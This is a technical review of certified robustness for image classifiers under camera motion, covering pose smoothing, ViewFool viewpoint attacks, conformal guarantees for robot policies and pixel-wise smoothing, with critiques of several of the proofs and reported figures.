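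For the smoothed classifiers, testing 100 poses instead of 5 exposed new failures in 22 of 24 comparisons, but never for more than eight of the 120 images. Hu and colleagues conclude that the 100-pose test is only slightly stronger and that either test can stand in for the worst case. This seems to overrate the 5-pose test, because eight images are 6.7 percentage points, about as much as the gain from smoothing in many of the comparisons above.

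The larger test also takes a lot of computation for a smoothed classifier, which needs 100 random camera motions for every prediction. Testing 100 poses for each test image therefore requires computing 10,000 images, or 1.2 million for the whole test set on one axis.

### The same test on a robot arm

On the robot arm, Hu and colleagues compared the base classifier with a smoothed one under all six motions, with the same limits of 1.25 cm and 2.5 degrees. The network was a ResNet-50 with plain training. The table shows at how many of the 114 test poses the classifier was right all ten times. With the camera at rest, the base classifier was right at 95 of the 114 poses.

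| Classifier | Sideways | Vertical | Depth | Pitch | Yaw | Roll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 87 | 89 | 91 | 88 | 85 | 94 |
| Smoothed | 90 | 93 | 94 | 88 | 86 | 95 |

Smoothing made no difference on pitch, where the published percentages, 77.1 and 77.2, both correspond to 88 of the 114 poses. On every other axis it gained between one and four poses, which could easily be luck. The direction agrees with the simulations, but the hardware experiment alone is weak evidence for smoothing. It is better evidence that small movements of a real camera cause errors, since the base classifier lost up to ten poses.

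Each smoothed prediction combined ten images from poses scattered around the tested pose, with a standard deviation of 0.625 cm or 1.25 degrees. To get this gain, a robot has to take or compute ten images for each object it classifies.

### Searching over all six coordinates

Other researchers have asked whether there is any viewpoint from which a classifier fails. In their tests, the camera can move a long way, usually in all six coordinates at once.

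*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) searches for a distribution of bad poses instead of a single one. It first trains a neural radiance field (NeRF) for each of 100 synthetic objects. A NeRF is a network that learns an object's shape and colours from pictures, here 100 per object, and can then compute its appearance from new poses. In each round, ViewFool draws 50 poses from the current distribution, computes an image and a loss for each, and moves the distribution towards the poses with high loss. A second term in the objective rewards a wide distribution. Without it, the distribution would shrink to a single pose, and nobody can place a real camera that exactly. After 100 rounds, or about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor, the centre of the distribution is the candidate for the worst viewpoint.

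When all six coordinates could vary, a ResNet-50 misclassified 98 of the 100 objects at that centre. It misclassified 91 when Dong and colleagues replaced the NeRF's picture with one from the original 3D model. The network also misclassified 54 percent of views from random poses in the same range and about 19 percent of ordinary views.

They also ran the search with some coordinates fixed:

| Free coordinates | Objects misclassified |
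|---|---|
| One angle: roll, up to 30° either way | 64% |
| One angle: around the object, full circle | 77% |
| One angle: over the object, through 140° | 81% |
| Three shifts | 67% |
| Three angles | 96% |
| All six | 98% |

Only the first row is one-axis camera motion. The next two also change a single number, but the camera moves around the object while staying pointed at it, so both its position and orientation change. The ranges are also far larger than in MetaRoom. Shifts go up to an eighth of the camera's distance from the object, and up to a quarter in depth, whereas MetaRoom's 5 cm at 2.8 m is about 1/56 of the distance. A classifier can be stable under small movements and still fail to recognise a chair from above.

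Dong and colleagues repeated the search with eight real objects and filmed each one from near the viewpoint they had found. ResNet-50 was wrong in at least 81 percent of the frames for seven of the objects. It recognised the eighth, an orange, in every frame.

The ImageNet-V test set contains 10,000 images of 100 synthetic objects, rendered from the viewpoint distributions that the search found against ResNet-50. Of 40 classifiers tested, most had scored 70 to 80 percent on ordinary views, but none reached 50 percent on ImageNet-V. This shows that bad viewpoints for one network are often bad for others too. It doesn't measure the worst case for the other 39 networks, because the search targeted only ResNet-50.

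Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, turned the attack into a training method. They let the search keep up to 15 clouds per object, to cover several bad regions, and used a faster kind of NeRF. This cut the search time per object from 8 hours to 3 minutes. They then trained networks on a mixture of ordinary photographs and images from the bad viewpoints.

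Training on bad viewpoints found by searching raised ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack from 9.0 to 59.6 percent on objects that the network had not seen in training. Training on random viewpoints raised it to only 33.5 percent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs stayed the same. The gains were much smaller on independent sets of real photographs. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles, accuracy rose only from 35.9 to 37.4 percent.

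ImageNet-V+, a larger test set from the same work, has about 100,000 images. Viewpoint training raised the Swin-B network's accuracy on it from 24.0 to 79.3 percent. This result probably overstates the method's benefit, because Ruan and colleagues used nine tenths of the 1,000 objects in these images for training.

They also tested vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures and can choose a label without special training. The best of them, a large version of BLIP-2, scored 77.4 percent on ImageNet and 57.9 percent on ImageNet-V+. The largest CLIP model they tried fell from 82.0 to 48.5 percent. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't show how the far stronger models of 2026 would perform. In 2026, Durand and colleagues found that smaller, specialised networks are still vulnerable to camera motion, including networks from the verification competition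 and a classifier that detects runways.

### What a passed test rules out

If a classifier is right at all 100 poses, the conclusions we can draw depend on how the testers chose those poses. Hu and colleagues describe their choice both as a grid search and as uniform sampling, and they don't give a spacing.

If the poses form an even grid, the test misses any failure that occurs only between neighbouring poses, which are about 2 mm apart over the 20 cm range of depth translation. The same number of poses covers some axes more finely than others. Between neighbouring poses, depth translation shifts even the points at the left and right edges of a MetaRoom image by less than 0.06 pixels, while yaw shifts the image by about a third of a pixel. With only five poses, the yaw shift is more than eight pixels. Engstrom and colleagues found scattered failing angles, which is a reason to take such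 gaps seriously.

If the poses are random, statistics gives a clean answer to a different question. Let p be the share of poses in the range at which the classifier fails. The chance that 100 independent random poses all miss the failures is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

If the failure rate is 3 percent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is just under 5 percent. So after 100 successes we can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. After ten successes, as on the robot arm, the limit is 26 percent, and after five it is 45 percent. Lowering the limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 poses, all of them successes.

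These limits apply to one image at a time. For the limits to hold at once for all 97 images that passed the yaw test, with 95 percent confidence, each must rise to about 7 percent.

The result does not show how the classifier performs at the worst pose. Three percent of a 20 cm range is 6 mm of camera positions, and the classifier could be wrong at every one of them. A vibrating camera passes through these positions briefly, and averaging over several images may correct the errors, but if the camera is fixed at one of them, the classifier stays wrong about that view. The limit also holds only for the distribution from which the testers drew the poses. A camera that spends most of its time near one end of the range may have a much higher failure rate.

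*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this statistical kind for robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images into movements. The paper considers a fixed camera that drifts as its mount shifts or warms up. Because a policy outputs a movement rather than a label, the paper measures how far the commanded action differs from the one the policy would command with the camera undisturbed.

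Split conformal calibration draws one camera pose at random from the allowed range for each of n trial runs and records the largest departure during the run. It then sorts the n results from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, where a is the accepted error rate. With 99 runs and a = 5 percent, this is the 95th value. A new run with a random pose is equally likely to land at any of the 100 possible ranks, so its largest departure stays within that value with a probability of at least 95 percent. The argument requires no model of the network or the scene, but the new run must come from the same distribution as the old ones. All six pose coordinates may vary together.

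The 95 percent in the conformal guarantee is the chance that a new run stays within the limit, so the policy can exceed that limit at the same bad poses every time without violating the guarantee. The 99 percent confidence of a smoothing certificate, by contrast, applies to every pose within the radius.

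## Probabilistic certificates from sampled camera poses

Random poses can also support a guarantee about every pose in a range if the sampling is part of the classifier. Hu and colleagues introduced this method, called camera motion smoothing, in 2022. It adapts the smoothing method of Cohen and colleagues by adding noise to the camera's position or angle instead of to the pixel values.

### A vote among nearby poses

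Start with any trained image classifier as the base classifier. Choose one of the six axes and a standard deviation σ for it, say 10 cm of depth translation. The smoothed classifier then works like this:

1. Draw a random motion ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute or photograph the image from the pose that lies ε away from the current one.
3. Ask the base classifier for its label.
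4. Repeat many times and return the label with the most votes.

As a formula, with p(y | image) for the probability that the base network gives to label y,

g(x) = the label y for which the average of p(y | φ(x, ε)) over random ε is highest.

The procedure counts votes. This is a special case of the formula's averaging of probabilities, in which each image's top label gets probability 1 and all other labels get 0.

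Some of the random poses fall outside the range that the certificate will cover. About a third lie more than σ from the current pose, and with σ = 10 cm, two or three in every thousand lie more than 30 cm away. Certifying the narrower range therefore requires a base classifier that can handle this wider range of views.

### Why motions along one axis add up

The proof requires camera motion to be resolvable in the sense of Li and colleagues, so that two motions in a row amount to one. In symbols, for every α there has to be a rule γ, smooth and reversible, such that

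φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ(β)).

If the rule is plain addition, γ(β) = α + β, the transformation is called additive. Gaussian blur is additive when its parameter is the squared width of the blur. A combined change of brightness and contrast is resolvable but not additive, because its brightness parameters don't simply add. If the change first adds b to every pixel and then multiplies by e^k, applying it with parameters (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives a single change of the same kind, with contrast k₁ + k₂ and brightness b₁ + e^(−k₁) · b₂.

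Rotating a flat image is not resolvable, because of the interpolation error that Fischer and colleagues had to bound. Hu and colleagues avoid this problem for camera motion, even though a moving camera also uncovers hidden surfaces, by projecting the point cloud afresh from the final pose instead of computing the second image from the first. They round to whole pixels and pick the nearest point only once, at the end, so errors don't build up.

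The function φ(x, α) is defined as a projection of the whole point cloud, although its notation suggests an operation on an image. The image x only marks the pose at which the motion starts. The proof therefore depends on a property of the point cloud, and warping the first photograph to produce the second view would not preserve that property.

What remains is to combine the motions themselves. Let the camera turn by R₁ and shift by t₁, and then, measured from its new pose, turn by R₂ and shift by t₂. The total turn is R₁R₂, and the total shift is

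t₁ + R₁t₂.

R₁ appears because the camera makes its second shift along its own axes, which the first motion has turned. Every one-axis motion is additive because it never combines turns with shifts. In pure translation the axes don't turn, so shifts of 3 cm and then 2 cm to the right add up to 5 cm. With turns around a single axis there are no shifts to combine, and the angles add.

### The certificate in metres and degrees

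Suppose the camera has moved by α along the chosen axis and the smoothed classifier runs at the new pose. Each vote uses a further random motion ε, and since the motions add, the image is φ(x, α + ε). The sampled poses follow the same bell curve as before, but centred on α instead of 0.

Imagine the axis as a ruler, with a mark at every position where the base classifier answers A. The marks stay where they are, and moving the camera only slides the bell curve along the ruler. Let A hold at least a share pA of the curve at the start, and every rival at most pB. As with pixel noise, the worst arrangement puts all the marks on one side of a single point, with the curve sliding away from them, and the same calculation shows that A keeps the lead as long as

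|α| < σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the same radius formula as for pixel noise, except that σ and the radius are in metres or degrees. The argument puts no condition on the pattern of marks, so it still holds when pixel values jump, even though such jumps leave a gradient attack with no gradient to follow.

A cautious user can set pB = 1 − pA, which assumes that all the other votes went to one rival class. The formula then simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.1 m, a radius of more than 0.1 m requires Φ⁻¹(pA) to exceed 1, so pA must be above 84.1 percent. If pA is 50 percent, the radius is zero.

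Since pA, the leading label's share, is unknown, Hu and colleagues use 100 random poses to pick that label and 1,000 to put a lower bound on pA with 99 percent confidence. The table gives the resulting radius for several vote counts, computed from the standard binomial bound with pB = 1 − pA.

| Votes for A out of 1,000 | Lower bound on pA | Radius | With σ = 10 cm | With σ = 2.5° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
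| 870 | 0.843 | 1.0σ | 10 cm | 2.5° |
| 940 | 0.920 | 1.4σ | 14 cm | 3.5° |
| 988 | 0.977 | 2.0σ | 20 cm | 5.0° |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 2.6σ | 26 cm | 6.5° |

Even a unanimous vote from 1,000 samples certifies only about 2.6σ. That many successes can't rule out a failure rate of 0.46 percent (0.01^(1/1000) is 0.9954), and the certificate must hold even if those failures occur at the worst possible poses. More samples raise the limit slowly, to 3.3σ with 10,000 unanimous votes and 3.9σ with 100,000. A larger σ increases the radius directly, but it requires the base classifier to recognise the object from a wider range of poses. Hu and colleagues tried only one σ per axis, so their results don't show when increasing σ stops helping.

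The noise does not have to be Gaussian. Li and colleagues derived conditions for other distributions and found that exponential noise generally gives a larger radius at equal variance and equal confidence. Uniform noise between −a and a would certify a radius of a · (pA − pB), which never exceeds a, but it would also keep the camera within a of its original position, which could matter for a real machine.

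### Translation and rotation together

The 2022 paper states a broader theorem, from which it derives the one-axis result. The camera may shift in any direction and also turn by an angle θ around one fixed axis. The noise has its own standard deviation for each of the three shifts and for the angle, and the certificate holds if

√( (θ/σθ)² + (tx/σx)² + (ty/σy)² + (tz/σz)² ) < ½ · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

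The proof works only if these combined motions add coordinate by coordinate, and in general they don't. A camera that yaws 90 degrees to the right and then moves 10 cm forwards ends up 10 cm to the right of its starting point, whereas adding the coordinates would put it 10 cm in front. The appendix contains a derivation of the correct rule, t₁ + R₁t₂, but also the claim that the motions add whenever the rotation axis is fixed. With a fixed axis, they add exactly when the second shift runs along that axis or the first motion contains no turn.

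The two rules differ only slightly at small angles, by about 2 mm for a yaw of 2.5 degrees and a sideways shift of 5 cm. Even a difference this small matters in a proof, and the theorem as stated is false when the noise is unequal.

The following counterexample uses artificial numbers. Suppose the noise is 1 mm sideways, 10 cm in depth and 2.5 degrees in yaw, and the base classifier answers A whenever the camera is within 4 mm of its original sideways position and B everywhere else. At the original pose, A gets 99.99 percent of the votes, so the theorem would certify any yaw up to about 9.5 degrees. If the camera yaws by 7.5 degrees, however, its depth noise points partly sideways, and the sideways spread of the random poses grows from 1 mm to about 13 mm. Only about 24 percent of the poses then stay within the 4 mm limit, so the smoothed classifier answers B even though the yaw is within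 the certified range.

An easy repair is to make the translation noise equally strong in all directions. Rotation then leaves the noise distribution unchanged, so the shifted poses have exactly the distribution that the proof assumes, and the theorem holds. For roll, only the sideways and vertical noise need to be equal. One matrix in the appendix does have the same σx in all three translation entries, but the next returns to three separate values, so the repeated σx looks like a slip rather than an assumption.

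None of this affects the one-axis certificate. R₁ is the identity under pure translation, and under pure rotation there is no shift for R₁ to rotate. The ruler argument relies only on these facts. It is also safer than the argument in the published appendix, which changes coordinates with a matrix that divides by two components of the rotation axis. At least one of those components is zero for pitch, yaw and roll. All the published experiments are one-axis, so no reported accuracy depends on the broader theorem.

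### Certified accuracy on the six axes

In the MetaRoom experiments, the radius always equals σ, so the top class needs roughly 870 of an image's 1,000 votes for certification if all the other votes are counted for a single rival class. The table shows certified accuracy as a percentage of the 120 test images, for plain and augmented training.

| Motion and radius | ResNet-18, plain | ResNet-18, augmented | ResNet-50, plain | ResNet-50, augmented |
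|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways, 5 cm | 70.0 | 83.3 | 50.8 | 70.8 |
| Vertical, 5 cm | 76.7 | 81.7 | 68.3 | 89.2 |
| Depth, 10 cm | 79.2 | 81.7 | 55.8 | 81.7 |
| Pitch, 2.5° | 63.3 | 86.7 | 56.7 | 86.7 |
| Yaw, 2.5° | 70.8 | 91.7 | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Roll, 7° | 60.8 | 88.3 | 63.3 | 88.3 |

Augmented training raised certified accuracy in all twelve comparisons. For ResNet-50 it added at least 20 percentage points on every axis. For ResNet-18 it added 21 to 28 points on the three rotations but only 3 to 13 on the translations. Augmentation helps because it trains the network on the same kind of images whose predictions are counted in the vote at test time. Some of the gain is better recognition. Under roll, the smoothed ResNet-18's benign accuracy rose from 81.7 to 95.8 percent, but the gap between benign and certified accuracy also shrank, from about 21 points to 7.5.

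These certificates miss very little for the augmented networks. In eleven of the twelve cases, certified accuracy is within six images of its upper limit, the accuracy in the hundred-pose test. For ResNet-18 under depth translation, both are 98 images. The exception is ResNet-50 under sideways translation, where 96 images passed the test and 85 were certified. With plain training, the gap reaches 15 images. An image that passes the test at every pose with only a thin majority cannot be certified.

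In one case, the plainly trained ResNet-18 under depth translation, Hu and colleagues report more certified images (95) than images that passed all hundred poses (94), so at least one image failed the test despite being certified. Its certificate could be false, which the 99 percent confidence allows for. Another explanation is that the certificate applies to an ideal classifier with unlimited votes, while the tested one had 100 votes per pose. At the edge of the radius, the proof guarantees only that A stays ahead, perhaps by 51 percent to 49, and with a margin that small, A fails to win a 100-vote count nearly half the time.

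False certificates are probably rare across the whole table. A certificate can only be false when the true pA is below the threshold, and most certified images likely have a pA well above it. Even if every attempt carried the full 1 percent risk, a set of 120 images would contain about one false certificate on average.

#### The two networks

The network matters less than the training. After augmented training, ResNet-50 had nine more certified images than ResNet-18 under vertical translation and six more under yaw, but fifteen fewer under sideways translation, and the two tied on the other three axes. With plain training, ResNet-18 did much better on all three translations. Hu and colleagues write that ResNet-18 was generally better within σ, which isn't quite right, because ResNet-50 was ahead by one image under yaw and three under roll.

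They also conclude that larger networks tend to be more certifiably robust after augmented training, because ResNet-50 did better at larger radii on most axes. Results from two networks on six axes are weak evidence for a general rule about size. Hu and colleagues found the opposite in their 2024 paper when they compared ResNet-50 with the larger ResNet-101 under pixel noise, and they cited the 2022 paper as having the same result.

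#### Larger radii

Certified accuracy falls as the radius grows and eventually reaches zero on every axis. For plainly trained networks, the decline is gradual. With augmented training, certified accuracy stays high until about 2σ under depth translation (20 cm) and yaw (5 degrees), but drops quickly beyond σ under vertical translation and pitch.

The point where the curves reach zero is a poor measure of the networks. If all votes that don't go to A count for a single rival, no image can have a certificate beyond 2.6σ with 1,000 samples, however good the classifier is. A certificate at 2σ allows only a dozen votes for classes other than A. Theקurves for depth and yaw stay high up to 2σ, which is quite a strong result because the base classifier must have been right almost always across the whole spread of poses.

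### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

Certifying a network in this way gives no guarantee for the original network run on single images. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certified robustness implies about security, describes how randomized smoothing first turns the model into a smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to that classifier.

A certificate for the smoothed classifier can cover poses where the base classifier is wrong. Suppose that a base classifier is wrong at every pose within half a centimetre of the original and right everywhere else. With σ = 10 cm, this band contains about 4 percent of the random poses, so pA is 0.96. Leaving sampling error aside, the smoothed classifier is certified for ±17 cm, although the base classifier is wrong in the middle of that range, including at the original pose.

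The smoothed classifier g must also sample images around the displaced camera pose. The certificate covers g's prediction at that pose, and g computes that prediction from the sampled images, so a single photograph from the displaced camera is not enough.

### What each prediction costs

There are two ways to get the extra images, and both are awkward.

One way to get the images is to compute them from a dense point cloud of the surroundings. In addition to the 100 images for each prediction, Hu and colleagues computed 1,100 for each certificate, or 132,000 for the MetaRoom test set on a single axis with a single network. They list both the computation and the need for a cloud of the entire environment as limitations. To save time, they kept every sixth or seventh point, then thinned those to a spacing of about 13.5 mm. One pixel covers about 7 mm at the object's distance, so if these figures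 are right, the background would show through gaps in the object. Hu and colleagues don't report how they dealt with that. The certificates hold for images from the thinned cloud, even if those images have such gaps.

The networks were also not trained on such images. In the code that Hu, Liu and colleagues released with the paper, the training images come straight from the simulator's camera, and only the test images are projections of the point cloud.

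To compute its votes, a robot also needs its camera's pose within the cloud. This requirement is strange for a method that protects against unknown camera motion. A robot with a full model of the room and an exact pose could compute the view from the original pose and classify that instead.

The other way is to move the camera and take real photographs. This needs neither a model of the room nor the exact pose, because the random motions start from wherever the camera happens to be. It does need time, a mechanism that can produce the right spread of motions, and a scene that stays still while the photographs are taken. Hu and colleagues computed no certificates in the robot-arm experiment, and their ten images per prediction could hardly have supported any. At 99 percent confidence, ten photographs with the same label give a lower bound of only 0.63 on pA, which certifies a radius of a third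 of σ, or about 2 mm. Covering the full 1.25 cm that they tested, twice their σ, would take at least 201 photographs, all with the same label. A radius of σ would take only 27 if they all had the same label, and more if any did not.

In their 2024 paper, Hu and colleagues described this sampling as "camera shaking" and kept the method as a baseline for a cheaper one.

### Uses and criticism since 2025

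Recent work has adopted the problem and the dataset more than the method. For example, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists Hu and all four co-authors of the 2022 paper as proposers of the competition's MetaRoom benchmark, but the benchmark requires deterministic proofs about the original network and uses no smoothing. Ladner and colleagues kept the same design for 2026.

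Durand and colleagues regard probabilistic guarantees as weaker than formal ones, and they object that the work of Hu and colleagues requires a point cloud of the scene. Both points are fair, but the point cloud is the harder obstacle, because the guarantee can be strengthened with little loss of radius. Raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9 percent would still leave 1,000 unanimous votes with a radius of about 2.5σ. Durand and colleagues also grant that probabilistic methods scale well and work for any architecture. Camera motion smoothing uses only the network's predictions, which is how it could handle a ResNet-50 over 10 cm in 2022, while the competition's MetaRoom networks have at most six layers.

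Huang and colleagues also sample camera poses, but only before deployment. Their robot policy acts on images from a single pose, so it needs no extra views at run time, but the guarantee doesn't cover the worst pose. To make the policy less sensitive to camera motion, they freeze its large image encoder and measure how far random camera motions shift the encoder's compact output. They then train the small network that follows the encoder to produce nearly the same movement across a whole box of such shifts. In simulated manipulation tasks, this reduced the calibrated limit on how far the robot's action could depart from the undisturbed one, and the robot could still do its tasks. The limit was larger when they trained on individual worst-case shifts instead.

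## Probabilistic certificates from pixel noise and a finite set of views

Smoothing over camera poses takes about a hundred views of the scene for every prediction. Hu and colleagues (2024) avoid this by returning to pixel noise, so their smoothed classifier needs only noisy copies of a single image. Other views are needed only for the certificate, which can be computed before the robot starts work.

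A single L2 ball around the original image is too small, since shifting one sharp edge by a pixel already leaves it. Pixel-wise smoothing therefore uses thousands of balls along the path of the camera:

1. Choose one axis and a range, such as depth translation of up to 10 mm either way, and place evenly spaced views across it.
2. Compute the image at each view from the point cloud.
3. Add noise to each image many times and estimate the probabilities of the top label and its closest rival. The radius formula for pixel noise then gives a ball around that image in which the label cannot change.
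4. Check that all the views have the same top label, and that the balls contain every image the camera could record between one view and the next.

If both checks succeed, the smoothed classifier keeps its label over the whole range. The last check is the difficult one.

### Camera motion as a change to pixels

The theory comes from Li and colleagues, who divide transformations into resolvable and differentially resolvable ones. A transformation φ is differentially resolvable if a second, resolvable transformation can turn the image at one parameter value β into the image at any other value α. Hu and colleagues use addition as the second transformation:

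φ(x, α) = φ(x, β) + (φ(x, α) − φ(x, β)).

This is true of any two images of the same size, so every transformation qualifies, and the category alone guarantees nothing. What matters is the size of the difference in brackets. Let M be the largest L2 distance between any image in the range and the nearest of the chosen views. The certificate holds if M is smaller than the smallest ball radius,

M < σ/2 · min over i of (Φ⁻¹(pA,i) − Φ⁻¹(pB,i)),

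where i numbers the views and σ is the standard deviation of the pixel noise.

For rotations of a flat image, Li and colleagues sample many angles and bound M with a limit on how fast the image can change between those angles. An image computed from a point cloud has no such limit, because its pixels jump from one colour to another. Hu and colleagues use these jumps to bound M.

### Why two views can cover everything between them

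As the camera moves, one 3D point colours a given pixel until that point leaves the pixel or a nearer point enters it. The camera positions at which a point colours the pixel form the point's "consistent camera motion interval". The pixel's value is constant within each interval and can change from one interval to the next. The intervals differ in length.

Suppose that no step is shorter than Δ and that neighbouring views are at most Δ apart. The pixel can then change at most once between two neighbouring views, because two changes would require a whole step to fit inside the gap, which is too short. Everywhere in the gap, the pixel therefore has the value it takes in one of the two end views. Different pixels change at different positions, so the image in between combines pixel values from both views.

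This patchwork is where the factor 1/2 comes from. Let D be the L2 distance between the two end views, and d₁ and d₂ the distances from the image in between to each of them. At every pixel, that image agrees with one view and differs from the other by the full amount, so

d₁² + d₂² = D².

The smaller of two numbers is never more than their average, so the smaller of d₁² and d₂² is at most D²/2. The nearer view is then at most D/√2 away. The worst case comes when half of the squared difference has appeared. In the paper's form, the condition is

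max over i of √( ½ · Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁)² ) < σ/2 · min over i of (Φ⁻¹(pA,i) − Φ⁻¹(pB,i)),

where xᵢ is the image at view i and the sum runs over all pixels and colour channels.

With σ = 0.5, and pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01 at every view, the right-hand side is about 1.16, so neighbouring views must differ by less than 1.16 × √2, or about 1.64. The squared difference must therefore be less than about 2.7. One pixel that flips from black to white in all three colour channels adds 3 to the squared difference, which breaks the condition on its own. Ninety pixels that each change by a tenth of the brightness range in every channel just satisfy it.

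The condition is stricter than necessary because it compares the largest gap with the smallest radius over the whole range. Comparing each gap with the radii of its two views would also be valid and could certify more images with the same computations.

### A gap in the covering lemma

Hu and colleagues measure a point's interval from the first camera position at which the point colours the pixel to the last. This interval equals the length of a step only if the point colours the pixel at every position in between. Their proof relies on this assumption, but the lemma does not state it, and occlusion can violate it.

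For example, suppose a camera moves sideways in a room like MetaRoom, with a wall 5.8 m away and a thin wire 2.8 m away. A wall point crosses a pixel in about 15 mm of camera movement, and a point on the wire in about 7.2 mm. The pixel first shows a black wall point. A white wall point replaces it, the black wire covers the white point 1 mm later, and the white point reappears once the wire has passed. By the paper's measure, the white point's interval is 15 mm long, so a spacing of 7.2 mm would be acceptable if nothing else in the image had a shorter interval. But one view can fall just before the white point appears and the next while the wire covers it. The pixel is black in both views, so the sum in the condition includes no change there, although the pixel turns white in between.

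The fix is to define Δ as the length of the shortest unbroken stretch of camera motion over which a point colours a pixel. The argument about steps then holds unchanged, but it may require more views.

The lemma's flaw probably had little effect on the experiments, where the views lie only thousandths of a millimetre apart. A shortcut in the implementation matters more. Hu and colleagues replaced the strict minimum of Δ over all pixels with a quantile of over 99 percent, to avoid what they regard as redundant views. In a MetaRoom image of 160 by 90 pixels, up to 144 pixels could then change more than once between neighbouring views, and a few high-contrast ones would be enough to exceed the budget of 2.7. Hu and colleagues point out that certified accuracy levels off as they add views, which is decent evidence that few of the certificates are wrong, but the theorem requires the strict minimum.

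Each certificate depends on separate probability estimates for thousands of views, and the chances of error add up. Keeping 99 percent confidence over 3,500 views requires each estimate to have at most a 0.01/3,500 chance of error. Hu and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. If the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies of each view the same label, the correction would lower the largest possible L2 radius only slightly, from about 3.3σ to 3.0σ.

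### Choosing the step from speed, or from one depth frame

Finding Δ directly requires the exact camera positions at which each point gains and loses each pixel. The second version of the method instead estimates Δ from how fast each point moves across the image. If a point moves a distance d across the image while it colours a pixel, and never moves faster than L pixels per metre of camera movement, then the interval of camera positions over which it colours that pixel is at least d/L long. L is a Lipschitz constant, equal to fx/Z for sideways translation. For depth translation of up to b in either direction, it is the larger of fx|X|/(Z − b)² and fy|Y|/(Z − b)².

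The estimate can only shorten the step, so it is safe but can require more views. For sideways and vertical translation it should not add any views, because the speed is constant and d/L is exactly the length of the interval. Yet the paper reports 3,100 views for sideways translation with the exact step and 5,000 with the estimated one. The implementation must have used a looser bound than the theorem, perhaps one top speed for all points.

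The third version chooses the step from a single depth frame. It has to allow for points that the frame does not contain, and does so with an assumption called δ-convexity. At every camera position in the range, each unseen point must project to within δ pixels of a seen point that is no farther from the camera. The step is then at most

(d − 2δ) / (L + C),

with d now the shortest distance that any seen point moves while it colours a pixel, and L the highest speed of any seen point. The unseen point may be δ pixels off at the start and again at the end, hence 2δ. C allows for unseen points that move faster than the seen ones. It is zero for sideways and vertical translation, where a more distant point always moves more slowly. The proof also picks one seen point that is close to the unseen one at both ends of its interval, whereas the definition lets the neighbour change from one camera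 position to the next.

The formula gives a usable step only if δ is less than half a pixel, because a point can move at most one pixel in either direction while it colours a pixel. In a room with MetaRoom's dimensions, a sideways shift of 5 mm uncovers a strip of wall about 0.36 pixels wide beside an object at 2.8 m. A wall point in the middle of the strip is 0.18 pixels from the nearest seen point, so the assumption can still hold. At about 14 mm the strip is a full pixel wide and its middle is half a pixel from the nearest seen point, so the one-frame version fails for this scene. Hu and colleagues tested that version at 5 mm for sideways translation and do not report the value of δ.

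A single frame also supplies only the step, while the certificate compares the true images at all the views, which include surfaces that the frame does not show. MetaRoom's full point cloud can supply those images. In an unscanned room, someone would have to take thousands of photographs at almost identical positions or accept computed images with holes.

### How many views, and how long it takes

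The baseline, camera motion smoothing, uses 10,000 random camera poses per certificate. The table shows how many computed images the three versions of pixel-wise smoothing needed instead.

| Motion and radius | Full cloud, exact step | Full cloud, step from speed | One depth frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, 10 mm | 3,500 | 5,100 | 5,900 |
| Sideways, 5 mm | 3,100 | 5,000 | 6,100 |
| Vertical, 5 mm | 3,200 | 4,800 | 6,000 |
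| Pitch, 0.25° | 3,800 | 5,300 | 6,500 |
| Yaw, 0.25° | 3,400 | 5,000 | 6,100 |
| Roll, 0.7° | 3,200 | 4,900 | 5,800 |

For depth translation and yaw, the number is 34 to 35 percent of the baseline's with the exact step and 59 to 61 percent with one frame.

The reduction depends on the baseline drawing 10,000 poses per certificate. In 2022, Hu and colleagues used 1,100, about a third of the number of views pixel-wise smoothing needs even in the version that uses the fewest. The reduction also depends on the radius, because the baseline draws the same number of poses for any radius, whereas pixel-wise smoothing needs more views to cover a wider range. At the same spacing, a radius of 100 mm in depth would take 35,000 views. Hu and colleagues report certified accuracy at 100 mm, but not how many views they used.

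For a depth translation of 10 mm, a certificate took 2,086 seconds with the baseline, 173 with the exact step, 280 with the step from speed and 480 with one frame. These times evidently exclude most of the work of computing the views, which Hu and colleagues count as offline preparation. The baseline spent about 0.2 seconds per pose, and at that rate 3,500 views would add about 730 seconds.

The 173 seconds also seem too short for 10,000 noisy copies of every view. That many copies would require 35 million runs of the network, or about 200,000 per second, which is more than one graphics card of the type used can manage with a ResNet-50. Either the computation used several cards or it used far fewer copies of each view.

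The clearer advantage comes after certification. A robot with pixel-wise smoothing needs one photograph per prediction and no knowledge of its own pose.

### What the 80 percent refers to

According to the abstract of the 2024 paper, pixel-wise smoothing achieves "approximately 80% certified accuracy while utilizing only 30% of the projected image frames". The 80 percent is relative to the certified accuracy of the baseline, camera motion smoothing. At a radius of 10 mm in depth, pixel-wise smoothing certified 39.2 percent of the test images and camera motion smoothing certified 49.1 percent, a ratio of about 80 percent.

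| Method, depth translation | Certified at 10 mm | Certified at 20 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Camera motion smoothing | 49.1% | 47.5% |
| Pixel-wise, full cloud | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| Pixel-wise, full cloud, with denoiser | 39.2% | 30.0% |
| Pixel-wise, one frame, with denoiser | 40.0% | 30.0% |

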